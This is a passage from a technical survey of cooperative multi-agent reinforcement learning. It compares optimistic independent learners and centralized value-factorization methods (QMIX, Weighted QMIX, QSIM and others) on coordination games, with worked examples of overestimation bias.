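The tests, with 30 runs per setting, compared a layout where agents could see each other choose equipment with one where they could not. Hysteretic agents that reduced downward steps to 70% or 90% of their normal size often learned to use two explosives when they could see each other choose, but did so in only two runs when they could not. Reducing these steps further, to 50%, helped when rewards were deterministic but drew agents toward the extinguisher when its reward was random.

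Lenient agents did well in several settings but struggled in the second layout when all rewards were random. The agents with intervals mostly chose two explosives in both layouts, although a few runs fell short when all rewards were random. Palmer and colleagues also added ten civilians who wandered around and blocked paths. The estimates then fluctuated, and the extinguisher often looked better than the explosive for a while, which led to long periods of miscoordination. The agents with intervals recovered.

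### Storing the best targets beside the network

Dam's deep maximum Q-learning stays closer to the original algorithm. In addition to its network, each agent keeps a dictionary that stores the highest target seen so far for each action in each group of similar states. The network trains toward these stored targets, so a teammate's mistake does not lower the target for an action that has worked before.

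To stop errors from accumulating, the agent reduces the future-value part of each stored target after using it:

new future value = d × old future value − (1 − d) × highest target in the current training batch

Suppose the stored future value is 12, its correct value is 10 and the highest target in the batch is also 12. With d = 0.8, the future value falls to 7.2. If the network next estimates the future value at 10, the resulting target is higher than the stored one and replaces it. The stored targets therefore drop unless the network keeps producing similar ones.

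Dam tested the method with two hunters and one prey. The reward was 10 for a joint catch and −10 for a failed solo attempt. On a 3 × 3 grid, the hunters came close to the best possible reward, whereas ordinary independent Q-learners failed even with much more exploration. The reduction was necessary because every run with d at 0.95 or above was unstable. The best results came at about 0.8.

The method did not scale well when every state had its own dictionary entry. The number of states rose from 1,680 on a 4 × 4 grid to 21,420 on a 6 × 6 grid. On the larger grid, even 700,000 initial steps of random exploration gave no clear advantage over ordinary independent Q-learning. An agent gains nothing from the dictionary in a state where it has not yet seen a successful catch.

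Grouping states by what lay within two steps of a hunter solved much of this problem, but an empty neighborhood then looks the same wherever the prey is, so the highest stored target doesn't indicate which way to go. Dam therefore applied the maximum only when a hunter and a teammate were both in position to catch the same prey, and used ordinary Q-learning elsewhere. Four hunters then learned to cooperate on 8 × 8 and 9 × 9 grids with four prey, even when each saw only a 7 × 7 area.

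The agents needed more than their own independent experience to get these results. Dam used full-state information during training to group states, and in the larger tests the hunters also shared one dictionary. The designer had to know which situations called for cooperation. The method still relies on the optimistic assumption that teammates will repeat their part of the best outcome. Lucky rewards can fade from the dictionary if they are rare, but frequent ones keep restoring the inflated target.

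### Learning values for next states

Jiang and Lu, in *I2Q*, use the next state as a substitute for the teammates' actions. If every agent sees the full state, the next state shows the combined effect of what they all did. Each agent therefore learns a value for moving from state s to state s′:

Q(s, s′) = r(s, s′) + γ × (highest Q(s′, s″) over the states s″ that can follow s′)

This value stays the same when teammates change their policies, because it depends only on which states the team can reach. An agent evaluates its own action by taking the highest value among the next states that can follow that action. In a deterministic game, this gives the same values for an agent's own actions as distributed Q-learning.

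Suppose each cell of the climbing game leads to a different final state. After playing a, agent 1 has seen final states with rewards of 11, −30 and 0. It assigns action a a value of 11 because its teammate could bring about the state with that reward. If the teammate plays b more often, the −30 state becomes more common in the buffer, but the values of the three states do not change.

In a large task, the agent cannot list every possible next state, so it trains a second network to predict the best one. This network maximizes

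λ × Q(s, predicted state) − (predicted state − observed next state)²

The first term favors valuable states, and the second keeps the prediction close to states that have followed the action. If λ is zero, the prediction moves toward the average next state, so the teammates' past mistakes affect it again. If λ is too high, the network predicts valuable states that the team cannot reach. In one set of tests, λ = 0.5 generally worked well, while λ = 10 prevented the agents from finding even a mediocre solution.

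Those tests used two to five agents, each moving along a line. The team received a reward of up to 1 per step near the center, up to 0.3 in a wider region farther out, and nothing in between. Independent learners, with or without hysteretic updates, always settled in the outer region, scoring about 30 points in 100 steps instead of the nearly 100 possible at the center. I2Q could escape to the center and did far better than both.

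This is weaker evidence about team size than it appears, because Jiang and Lu widened the central region as they added agents. Under their formula, the region covers 1.3% of all possible positions with two agents and 6.2% with five, so the larger teams did not have to find a rarer solution.

Jiang and Lu also divided the joints of simulated robots among the agents. In the tests with full observation, I2Q had no clear advantage over ordinary independent learning when six agents controlled a walking robot, but it did better when eight agents controlled a four-legged one. I2Q won 42% to 89% of battles on four maps in the StarCraft combat benchmark. They acknowledge that decentralized methods may still do worse than centrally trained ones on the benchmark's hard maps.

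I2Q also needs a way to choose among equally good joint actions. The proposed solution adds a small random reward to each transition, fixed before training and the same for all agents. If this reward is at most (1 − γ) × δ, it can add at most δ to any return, so breaking ties this way lowers the team's return under the original reward by at most δ. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, the extra reward can be at most 0.001. The agents don't need to communicate during training, but they must start with the same random function.

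Random transitions can still inflate the values, because the agent treats a lucky next state as one that its teammates could bring about. Jiang and Lu bound the resulting error by

(highest reward − lowest reward)/(1 − γ) × (1 − p)/(1 − γp)

where p is the lowest probability, over all states and own actions, that the assumed next state follows if the teammates play their best reply. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no two returns can differ by more than 10. The bound is 9.1 for p = 0.5, 5.3 for p = 0.9 and 0.9 for p = 0.99, so it guarantees little unless the game is almost deterministic.

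The actual errors can be smaller because the second term in the network's objective favors next states that occur often. Jiang and Lu added random movement to the game with three agents, where one action moved an agent by at most 0.1. I2Q always escaped the outer region when the random movements were at most 0.02 or 0.03, but only sometimes when they were up to 0.04 or 0.05.

### Averaging over chance before taking the maximum

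Best possible Q-learning, from the same two researchers, separates the effects of chance and teammates by keeping teammates' policies fixed while collecting data. In its table version, training consists of epochs. At the start of each, every agent chooses one action for each state and plays it throughout. On a random subset of states this action is random, and elsewhere it is the one with the highest current value. The agent then averages the targets within an epoch and compares the averages across epochs:

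new Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = max{ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ), average target for aᵢ in state s during one epoch }

In the partially stochastic climbing game, agent 1's action b yields an average reward of −30 in epochs when agent 2 plays a, 7 when agent 2 plays b, and 6 when agent 2 plays c. The highest of these averages is 7, while the highest single reward is 14.

The epochs make up for not knowing the teammates' actions. Agent 1 doesn't know what agent 2 is playing, but it can assume that agent 2 plays the same action in a given state throughout an epoch. The agents must therefore begin and end their epochs together. Jiang and Lu prove that the values converge to the correct ones in stochastic games. They describe this as the first such guarantee for decentralized learners, although Yongacoglu and colleagues gave one two years earlier.

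The proof assumes exact averages, but in practice noise can inflate an epoch's average. If agents play (b, b) 20 times in an epoch, the average exceeds 11 with a probability of 0.6%. The chance of this happening at least once in 100 such epochs is 45%, and once it happens, the maximum retains the error. Longer epochs greatly reduce the risk. With 100 plays per epoch, the probability for a single epoch falls to about two in a billion.

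Longer epochs also mean that fewer fit in the same training time. Ideally, the agents need one epoch for each joint action, because a single epoch can test a different joint action in every state. That is 256 epochs for four agents with four actions each, but about 129 million for 17 agents with three actions each. Jiang and Lu estimate that the total amount of data is similar to what a joint-action learner needs.

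The tabular version came very close to the best possible return on 20 random stochastic games with four agents, 30 states and 256 joint actions. Ordinary and hysteretic independent learners did clearly worse. A version that kept all its experience in one buffer did better than independent Q-learning but worse than the version with separate epochs.

The neural-network version uses a single buffer because separate epochs take too much data in large tasks. One network learns average targets, and a second network learns from these averages, giving full weight to those above its own estimate and a smaller weight λ to those below. This resembles hysteretic Q-learning, except that the asymmetry applies to averages instead of individual outcomes.

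Using a single buffer weakens the method's main advantage because averages over it again mix the teammates' old and new policies. Jiang and Lu note that, in theory, the buffer must cover almost the whole range of teammates' policies to guarantee the best result.

Network errors also cause overestimation if λ is zero. The best λ ranged from 0.01 in the game of agents on a line to 0.85 on one StarCraft map. With λ = 0.01, three agents reached the center of their lines in more than half of eight runs at every noise level tested. The noise sometimes made an agent jump to its mirror position on the other side of the center instead of moving as intended. Both positions give the same reward, so this noise slows the agents but doesn't create misleadingly high rewards.

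In the largest test, 17 agents jointly controlled a simulated humanoid robot, and best possible Q-learning did considerably better than the other decentralized methods. Jiang and Lu see this as evidence that the method scales well. But every agent saw the robot's full state, and the single-buffer version does not meet the conditions of the proof. The result shows that the method can be useful with many agents, but not that 17 agents can find their best joint policy with a manageable amount of data.

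### Sampling possible next states

MaxMax Q-learning, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, is again based on the idea that an agent can infer what its teammates did from the next state. Each agent trains models to predict the range of next states that could follow its action. It draws M possible states from this range, computes a target for each, and learns from the highest. The two maxima in the name are taken over the possible next states and over the agent's actions in each.

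Unlike I2Q, this method does not need a separate value function for pairs of states, but its sample may miss the best next state. If the states close enough to the best one make up 5% of the predicted range, 20 random samples include at least one of them 64% of the time. If every sampled state is reachable and the value estimates are correct, the sampled maximum cannot exceed the true value, and missing the best state causes underestimation.

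Maximization bias has the opposite effect. With 20 equally good next states and errors spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the highest estimate is on average 0.45 too high. More samples make the agent less likely to miss the best state, but they also increase this bias.

Early in training, exploration produces a wide range of next states. The range narrows as the agents behave more consistently, which makes the best state easier to find if they are heading toward the right solution. If they settle on a worse one, the best state may fall outside the range. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the range includes the best state, though their tests suggest it usually does. They report that the method often outperformed existing approaches on tasks prone to relative overgeneralization.

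The theory assumes a deterministic environment. With random transitions, the range also includes lucky next states, which inflate the values as they do in I2Q.

### Using optimism only for exploration

*Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration*, a 2025 method, uses optimistic estimates to choose exploratory actions but not as targets for the main value function. A lucky reward can therefore make agents try an action too often without directly inflating the value they use for their final choice. In the partially stochastic climbing game, the optimistic estimate for action b may rise to 14 while b's ordinary value is still an average of its rewards.

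For independent learners, this protection has a price, because the ordinary value of a still includes the penalties. Suppose both agents prefer c, and their optimistic estimates lead them to choose a in 90% of exploratory moves and b or c in 5% each. Action a then has the highest average for both agents only if they explore in more than about 39% of rounds. Better exploration produces more successful outcomes, but the agents still need a value function that can make use of them. (The original method relies on central training for this.)

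### Optimistic policy gradients

Agents can also be optimistic in policy-gradient methods, which change the probability of an action according to its advantage (how much better its outcome was than expected). In their 2025 analysis of optimism as risk-seeking, Zhang and colleagues describe earlier optimistic policy-gradient methods as favoring higher value estimates so that agents don't give up on a joint action too early.

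An agent can shrink its negative advantages, say to a tenth of their size. An outcome 20 points below expectation then counts as only 2 below, so a teammate's mistake has less effect on what the agent learns. This assumes, as hysteretic Q-learning does, that teammates caused most of the bad outcomes.

The update also shrinks negative advantages caused by chance. When both agents play b in the partially stochastic climbing game and expect 7, the payoffs of 14 and 0 have advantages of 7 and −7, which should cancel out. With the negative advantage reduced to −0.7, b appears 3.15 points better than expected on average, so the agents shift further toward it.

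Zhang and colleagues regard most earlier optimistic methods as heuristics and propose a mathematical basis for them. Their agents evaluate the current joint policy by imagining a better one, with a penalty that grows with its distance from the current policy. For one agent's action in a game with a single state, the resulting value is equivalent to

(1/β) × ln( average of e^(β × payoff) over the teammates' current choices )

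The exponential gives high payoffs much more weight than low ones, and β controls how strongly. As β approaches zero, the value approaches the ordinary average. As β grows, it approaches the maximum. For agent 1 in the original climbing game, with a random partner, the values are:

| β | Action a | Action b | Action c |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 (average) | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.01 | −4.9 | −4.3 | 1.7 |
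| 0.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| very large (maximum) | 11 | 7 | 5 |

Even β = 0.1 makes agent 1 rank action a first. Agent 1 then evaluates a as if its partner chose the matching action 74% of the time and the action that leads to −30 only 1% of the time. This would make a worth 7.8, but the penalty for assuming a different policy lowers its value to 3.0.

The imagined policy can be joint, so the agents can coordinate their choices in ways that separate policies could not. Zhang and colleagues allow this because the calculation would otherwise be intractable. The agents' real policies are still separate, so the imagined improvement may be greater than any they can achieve independently.

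In principle, this approach can be optimistic about teammates' actions without being optimistic about random outcomes. Its definition averages over random next states for each joint action before applying the exponential to the values of the joint actions. If (b, b) leads to a state worth 14 or 0 with equal probability, its value before the exponential is 7 for any β (ignoring discounting).

An independent learner cannot follow this order, because it doesn't know which outcomes came from the same joint action. The decentralized algorithm therefore applies the exponential to each outcome and averages the results. Suppose V(s′) is the value of the next state. With deterministic transitions, each joint action has only one next state, so

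e^(βr) × e^(βγV(s′)) = e^(β × [r + γV(s′)])

is exactly the quantity that the agent needs to average over its teammates' choices. With random transitions, the agent should first average V(s′) for each joint action and then take the exponential. Averaging the exponentials instead gives a higher result, by the same inequality that causes maximization bias.

For the state worth 14 or 0, which has a true average of 7, the decentralized calculation gives 9.3 with β = 0.1 and 13.3 with β = 1. The best joint action, (a, a), is worth 11, so the larger β makes (b, b) look better than it. A smaller β reduces the overestimate but gives more weight to the penalties that teammates cause while they are still learning.

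## Learning joint-action values centrally: what it fixes and what it costs

An independent learner cannot distinguish a teammate's mistake from bad luck because it doesn't observe its teammates' actions. But developers often train a team in simulation, where they can record every agent's action, and then have each agent act on its own observations. Researchers call this "centralized training with decentralized execution". It lets a learner estimate the expected value of each joint action, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

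### A separate average for each joint action

In the partially stochastic climbing game, a central table, like Lauer and Riedmiller's lists, keeps the payoffs of (b, b) separate from the −30 penalties, so the payoffs recorded for (b, b) average 7. After 100 plays of (b, b), that average is typically off by about 0.7, much less than the 4-point lead of (a, a). The learner also doesn't need the optimistic assumption. If agent 2 changes its behavior, some entries receive more data, but their correct values stay the same.

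*Logical Team Q-learning* (Cassano and Sayed, 2020) keeps a small table for each agent and updates it in two ways. The first update averages an agent's outcomes only over steps in which all its teammates took their currently preferred actions. With this update alone, if both agents prefer b, agent 1's entry for b approaches 7 instead of 14, but its entry for a approaches −30, so the team would stay at (b, b). The second, optimistic update raises an entry to the best expected value over the teammates' actions. The entry for a then rises to 11, and both agents can switch to a. The maximum is harmless here because it applies to expected values, but the agents need to know those values for each joint action.

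Methods that record every agent's actions can still coordinate poorly. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) includes the climbing game in 25-round episodes, where playing (a, a) every round earns 275 and playing (b, b) every round earns 175. COMA and MADDPG, which train separate policies using a central value network, averaged 185 and 170. Independent deep Q-learners averaged 195, with wide variation. In the penalty game with k = −25 or lower, all three scored about 50, the return from the safe action b.

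### One term per agent

Value factorization avoids the search through all joint actions by building the joint-action value from one term per agent. The simplest version, value decomposition networks (VDN), adds the terms:

Q_tot(s, a₁, ..., aₙ) = Q₁(s, a₁) + ... + Qₙ(s, aₙ)

A sum is highest when every term is highest, so each agent can maximize its own term. Eight agents with five actions each then compare 40 numbers instead of 5⁸ = 390,625. Training adjusts all the terms together so that their sum matches the team's target. After training, each agent keeps only its own term.

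When the joint value is a sum of per-agent values, switching one agent's action changes it by the same amount whatever the teammates do. But in the climbing game, switching agent 1 from b to a gains 41 if agent 2 plays a and loses 37 if agent 2 plays b. If all nine joint actions are equally frequent in the data, the best-fitting sum gives each cell its row mean plus its column mean minus the overall mean. The fitted value is 8.8 for (c, c) and −9.2 for (a, a). The agents end up with the same preferences as independent averaging learners with random partners.

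*QMIX* (2018) replaces the sum with a more flexible mixing function:

Q_tot = f(Q₁, ..., Qₙ), where f never decreases when one of the terms increases

This property, called monotonicity, lets the agents maximize separately, because raising any agent's term can't lower the total. The mixing function is a small neural network with non-negative weights. Another network, called a hypernetwork, computes these weights from the full state, so the mixture can differ between states.

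In a two-step test game, agent 1 first chooses between two payoff tables. One always gives a reward of 7. The other gives 8 if both agents play B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. VDN's best-fitting sum of per-agent values puts (B, B) at only 6.5, so VDN chose the table that always gives 7. QMIX represented the payoffs accurately and received 8. A follow-up paper, *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), used random payoff tables for two to four agents, whose highest payoff was always 10. QMIX estimated this maximum significantly more accurately than VDN did.

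### Why no monotonic mix fits the climbing game

A monotonic function cannot reproduce the climbing game, because agent 1's ranking of its actions depends on what agent 2 does. When agent 2 plays a, agent 1's action a yields 11 and b yields −30, so Q₁(a) would have to be higher than Q₁(b). When agent 2 plays b, agent 1's action a yields −30 and b yields 7, so Q₁(b) would have to be higher than Q₁(a). These requirements contradict each other, so a larger network or more data would not help.

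The closest monotonic fit, with equal weight on each squared error, is:

| Agent 1 ↓ / Agent 2 → | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 4.25 | −17.67 | 4.25 |
| **b** | −17.67 | −17.67 | 4.25 |
| **c** | 4.25 | 0 | 5 |

The fitted value is highest at (c, c), the pair that averaging learners also settle on. The fit undervalues (a, a) by 6.75, even though it uses the correct expected payoff for every joint action.

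A sum of terms for small groups of agents can represent more value functions than a sum of single-agent terms. Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019), in *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested neural networks on a climbing game with six agents and 729 joint actions, only one of them optimal. A sum of single-agent terms missed the optimal joint action in all ten runs, while a sum with one term for each of the 15 pairs of agents found it every time. But agents can't maximize the pair terms separately, since each agent's action affects five of them.

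More capacity did not always help. A sum of values over all groups of three agents missed the optimum in every run. A network with a separate output for every joint action could represent the payoffs exactly, but training left a large error on the best joint action. Its average loss was 2.7, and missing the optimum gives a loss of 3, which implies that it found the optimum in only one run out of ten.

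### Weighted QMIX

Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (*Weighted QMIX*, 2020) attribute the wrong choice to weighting all errors equally. A team needs an accurate value for its best joint action more than for joint actions it will never use. Their idealized method gives errors on the best joint action a weight of 1 and all other errors a smaller weight α.

In a game from Zhu and colleagues, two agents receive 3 if both play A, −6 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, the closest monotonic fit gives −4.2 to every joint action that includes A, so the agents avoid A. With α = 0.5, the closest fit gives 3 to (A, A) and −3 to everything else. The values of the other joint actions are less accurate, but both agents choose A.

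Rashid and colleagues state that a small enough α always gives the best joint action the highest fitted value, but ties between fitted values can still lead the agents to choose a different action. In the climbing game with α = 0.01, the closest fit gives the same value, 10.7, to all four combinations of a and c. Each agent's own term is still higher for c, because c earns a higher reward than a when the partner plays b. The agents would therefore play (c, c) and receive 5. A fit that gives (a, a) alone the highest value has a larger weighted error, 14.6 instead of 11.8.

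The idealized weights also require knowing the best joint action. The practical versions therefore train another network that takes all the agents' actions as input and has no monotonic restriction. The factored network selects a joint action for the next state, and the unrestricted network estimates that action's value. One version, Optimistically-Weighted QMIX, gives a training example full weight when the factored network's estimate is below the target, and weight α otherwise.

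This resembles hysteretic Q-learning, and the factored network can overvalue lucky rewards for the same reason. But the targets take next-state values from the unrestricted network, which gives high and low outcomes equal weight, so the overestimates do not pass directly from one state to the next.

Rashid and colleagues tested eight predators with a penalty of −2 whenever one tried to catch prey alone. QMIX never learned to earn a positive reward, while both weighted versions solved the task. QPLEX, a factored method that can represent any joint-action values, also failed. In a StarCraft battle with 24 agents, the weighted versions succeeded under both exploration schedules tested, while QMIX failed under the one with more exploration. On another map, corridor, the weighted versions failed and only QMIX with extended exploration won any battles. Changing the design of the unrestricted network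 improved the weighted versions considerably, so this extra network can itself cause problems.

### Central evaluation without factorization

Dec-ADQN (Bhati et al., 2026) drops the mixing function. A central network takes the full state and every agent's action as input and estimates the value of taking that joint action and then following the agents' current policies. Each agent trains its own network toward the same targets, with only its own action and observations as input. No monotonic restriction applies because the agents' values don't have to combine into a joint value.

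The agents still average over what their teammates do, so they can get stuck at (b, b) in the climbing game even if the central network correctly values (a, a) at 11. The method's convergence theorem guarantees only that, with exact values and one agent changing its policy at a time, the team reaches a policy that no agent can improve alone. This includes (b, b).

Bhati and colleagues tested Dec-ADQN on five kitchen layouts in OvercookedV2, where two agents prepare and deliver soup while seeing only a small area around them. Over five runs per layout, it matched or outperformed independent Q-learning, VDN, QMIX and QPLEX on every layout. Its advantage was clearest in the layouts that required close coordination. In one of these, agents could pass ingredients across a counter. Dec-ADQN agents learned to do this in some runs and to walk around the counter in others. VDN was the only other method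 whose agents delivered any soup there, and they always walked around.

In StarCraft-style battles, Dec-ADQN was competitive on most maps but did worse than the factored methods when unit types and starting positions were random. Bhati and colleagues suggest that this randomness makes each agent average over too many different situations. They found that fixing the unit types or positions improved Dec-ADQN's results, but note that this may help other methods too.

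### The maximum over many noisy joint values

Central learners don't keep a lucky reward forever, but they still take a maximum over estimated values in the next state. This causes the same maximization bias as in ordinary Q-learning, except that the maximum now covers |A|ⁿ joint actions. *QSIM* derives an upper bound on this bias.

Suppose the estimate for each joint action has a Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The highest estimate can't exceed the highest true value plus the highest error, so the bias is at most E[max error]. For any positive number t:

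1. By Jensen's inequality, e^(t × E[max error]) ≤ E[e^(t × max error)].
2. The largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum, so the right-hand side is at most the sum of E[e^(t × error)] over all joint actions. For Gaussian errors, this sum is |A|ⁿ × e^(t²s²/2).
3. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max error] ≤ n ln|A| / t + ts²/2.
4. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2n ln|A|) / s.

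Substituting this value of t gives

bias ≤ s × √(2n ln|A|)

The bound grows with the square root of the number of agents, so four times as many agents double it. With five actions per agent, it compares with two simple cases as follows:

| Agents | Joint actions | Upper bound | Bias with independent errors | Bias with a sum of agents' terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 2.5s | 2.0s | 1.6s |
| 8 | 390,625 | 5.1s | 4.7s | 3.3s |

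Both cases assume that all joint actions are equally good. If one is clearly best, the bias can be much smaller, as with a single agent.

Errors in a factored network are also correlated across joint actions. If the network overestimates agent 1's action a, it overestimates every joint action that includes a. The last column of the table assumes independent errors in the agents' own terms, scaled so that each joint value still has an error of s. The derivation of the bound doesn't assume independence, so the bound also holds for correlated errors, but it may be far from the actual bias, which would average zero if every joint action had exactly the same error.

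The formula also doesn't show how s depends on team size. Suppose a table-based learner spreads a million samples evenly over the joint actions, and each reward has a standard deviation of 1. With two agents, each joint action gets 40,000 samples, s is 0.005 and the bound is about 0.013. With eight agents, each joint action gets fewer than three samples, s is 0.625 and the bound is 3.2. Most of this increase comes from less data per joint action. Factorization can reduce s because each agent's term is estimated from samples of many joint actions, though a poor fit adds its own errors.

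### When the mixing network amplifies the error

QMIX can overestimate values far more than one would expect from a single noisy maximum. In *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2021), Pan, Rashid and colleagues used QMIX to train three predators to catch a faster prey. Its value estimates grew without limit and its performance collapsed, even though it used Double DQN.

Stronger versions of familiar remedies also failed. Clipped double Q-learning, which limits targets by using the lower of two estimates, slowed the growth of the agents' terms, but the mixing network's weights kept growing, so the joint value still exploded. Penalizing a steep mixing function made the agents' terms grow instead. Combining the two did not solve the problem either.

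Pan and colleagues therefore penalize the joint value directly for moving away from the return the team actually received. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the combined target is equivalent to

(usual target + λ × actual return) / (1 + λ)

With a usual target of 30, an actual return of 10 and λ = 0.5, the combined target is 23.3. Actual returns therefore keep lowering the target when an estimate explodes. The value of λ needs tuning, since a small one failed to prevent the collapse and a large one slowed learning.

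They also replace the maximum in the usual target with a softmax average, which weights each joint action in proportion to e^(β × value). Averaging over every joint action would take too much computation, so they include only the greedy joint action and those that differ from it in one agent's action. For eight agents with five actions each, that leaves 33 joint actions. Training took 5.2 hours, compared with 4.8 for QMIX and 10.7 for a softmax over all joint actions. Using the smaller set also performed better than using all joint actions, probably because the value estimates in the smaller set were more reliable.

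The complete method had the smallest bias of the eight algorithms compared in the predator task, and it outperformed QMIX in all four StarCraft battles tested. The penalty was needed for stable learning, and the softmax mainly made learning more efficient.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer*, explain how training itself can amplify an error. Suppose the target is too high by Δ. A training step with learning rate α raises each agent's term in proportion to the mixing function's slope, meaning how much the joint value rises when that term rises by 1. The higher terms then pass through the same slopes again, so the joint value increases by about

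2 × α × Δ × (sum of the squared slopes)

With three agents, α = 0.01 and Δ = 1, one step raises the joint value by 0.06 if the slopes are 1. If the slopes are 10, it raises the value by 6, which is six times the gap to the inflated target, so the step overshoots. This calculation leaves out changes to the mixing network, which can add to the effect.

Their algorithm, DEMAR, addresses both sources of error. It lowers the targets by training several copies of the agents' networks and the mixing network, then taking the lowest estimate from a random subset of the copies. It limits amplification by penalizing large weights in the mixing function. DEMAR was the only method tested that learned stably on all three tasks in one set of experiments and on all four noisy StarCraft maps in another. On one of these maps, neither part prevented overestimation alone, but the two together did. The comparison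 on the first three tasks included a softmax version of QMIX, which failed on two of them. It apparently did not include the return penalty that Pan and colleagues had found essential.

### Averaging over similar actions

*QSIM* uses the same short list of joint actions as Pan and colleagues but weights them by their similarity to the greedy joint action instead of by estimated value. An overestimated action therefore doesn't gain weight just because its estimate is high. A separate network learns to predict what the agents will observe next, and two actions count as similar if the network represents their effects similarly. The weight is proportional to e^(3 × similarity), so an identical action gets about 20 times the weight of an unrelated one.

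The following table gives the median percentage of StarCraft battles won over five runs:

| Map | QMIX | Pan and colleagues | QSIM with QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z (easy) | 97.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 10m_vs_11m (hard) | 76.0 | 16.5 | 97.9 |
| MMM2 (very hard) | 38.3 | 72.4 | 75.6 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z (very hard) | 15.0 | 0.4 | 57.1 |

QSIM also reduced the gap between estimated and actual returns, and added less than 1% to QMIX's training time. Another method, RIIT, did better than QSIM on the last map, with 65.6%. QSIM's advantage over QMIX was smaller when unit types and positions were random, since the same action could then have very different effects.

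The proof that this average never exceeds the greedy value requires the weights to sum to 1 over the whole list. In the published formula, they sum to 1 for each agent, so the total must also be divided by the number of agents.

Averaging near the greedy joint action has a drawback in games that punish miscoordination. Suppose a central network has learned the climbing game's payoffs exactly, so its greedy joint action is (a, a). The list of nearby joint actions then also contains two with a payoff of −30 and two with a payoff of 0. If the three actions are unrelated, QSIM's weights give the game a value of 8.6 instead of 11. The softmax average with β = 0.05, the setting that Pan and colleagues used in their predator tasks, gives only 1.4. With either value, a team offered a sure reward of 9 instead of the game would wrongly take the 9. Softening the maximum can thus partly restore the bias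 against risky actions that keeps averaging learners away from a.

### Different causes, different cures

Distributed Q-learning overestimates values because it keeps lucky outcomes, so its error grows with more data. A central table is biased because it chooses among estimates that are still inaccurate, but this bias shrinks as the table gets more data on each joint action.

Softening the maximum over next actions would therefore not fix distributed Q-learning. The one-state example with rewards of +1 and −1 has only one action to average over, so the estimate would still climb toward 10. Likewise, recording the teammates' actions doesn't remove a central learner's bias, because network errors can cause it even when no payoff is random.
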